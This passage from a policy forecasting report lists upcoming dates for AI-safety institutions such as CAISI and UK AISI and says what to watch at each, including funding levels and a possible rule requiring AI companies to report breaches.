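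| Early January 2027 | The new Congress meets and unfinished bills expire | A new CAISI bill, and whether it authorises $20 million or $100 million |
| 1 February 2027 | Legal deadline for the president's fiscal 2028 request, which presidents often miss | A request for CAISI above $28 million |
| 1 or 12 February 2027 | Super Intelligence Force report | Compulsory incident reporting, or permanent posts in a named agency |
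| 2 February 2027 | Six months of EU enforcement | A formal evaluation of a model |
| April 2027 | Likely start of UK AISI's extra £120 million | The number of years it covers, and senior technical job notices |
| 1 October 2027 | US fiscal 2028 begins | The first full-year budget written under a Democratic Congress |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois audits begin | Qualified auditors, and state staff who can check their work |

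The Super Intelligence Force's report may attract the most attention. The force's charter proposes examining whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. A forecaster should treat a recommendation to require this like a newly introduced bill.

Some important events have no set date. CAISI could get a permanent director at any time, and British ministers have not said when they will amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover serious AI incidents. UK AISI's next official staff count may appear in a different place, because the department that published the last one no longer exists.

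If the final fiscal 2027 law gives CAISI only $10 million, its next chance of a larger regular budget will come in October 2027. Given the usual delay between funding and useful work, most staff hired with that larger budget would not be testing models until late 2028 or 2029.
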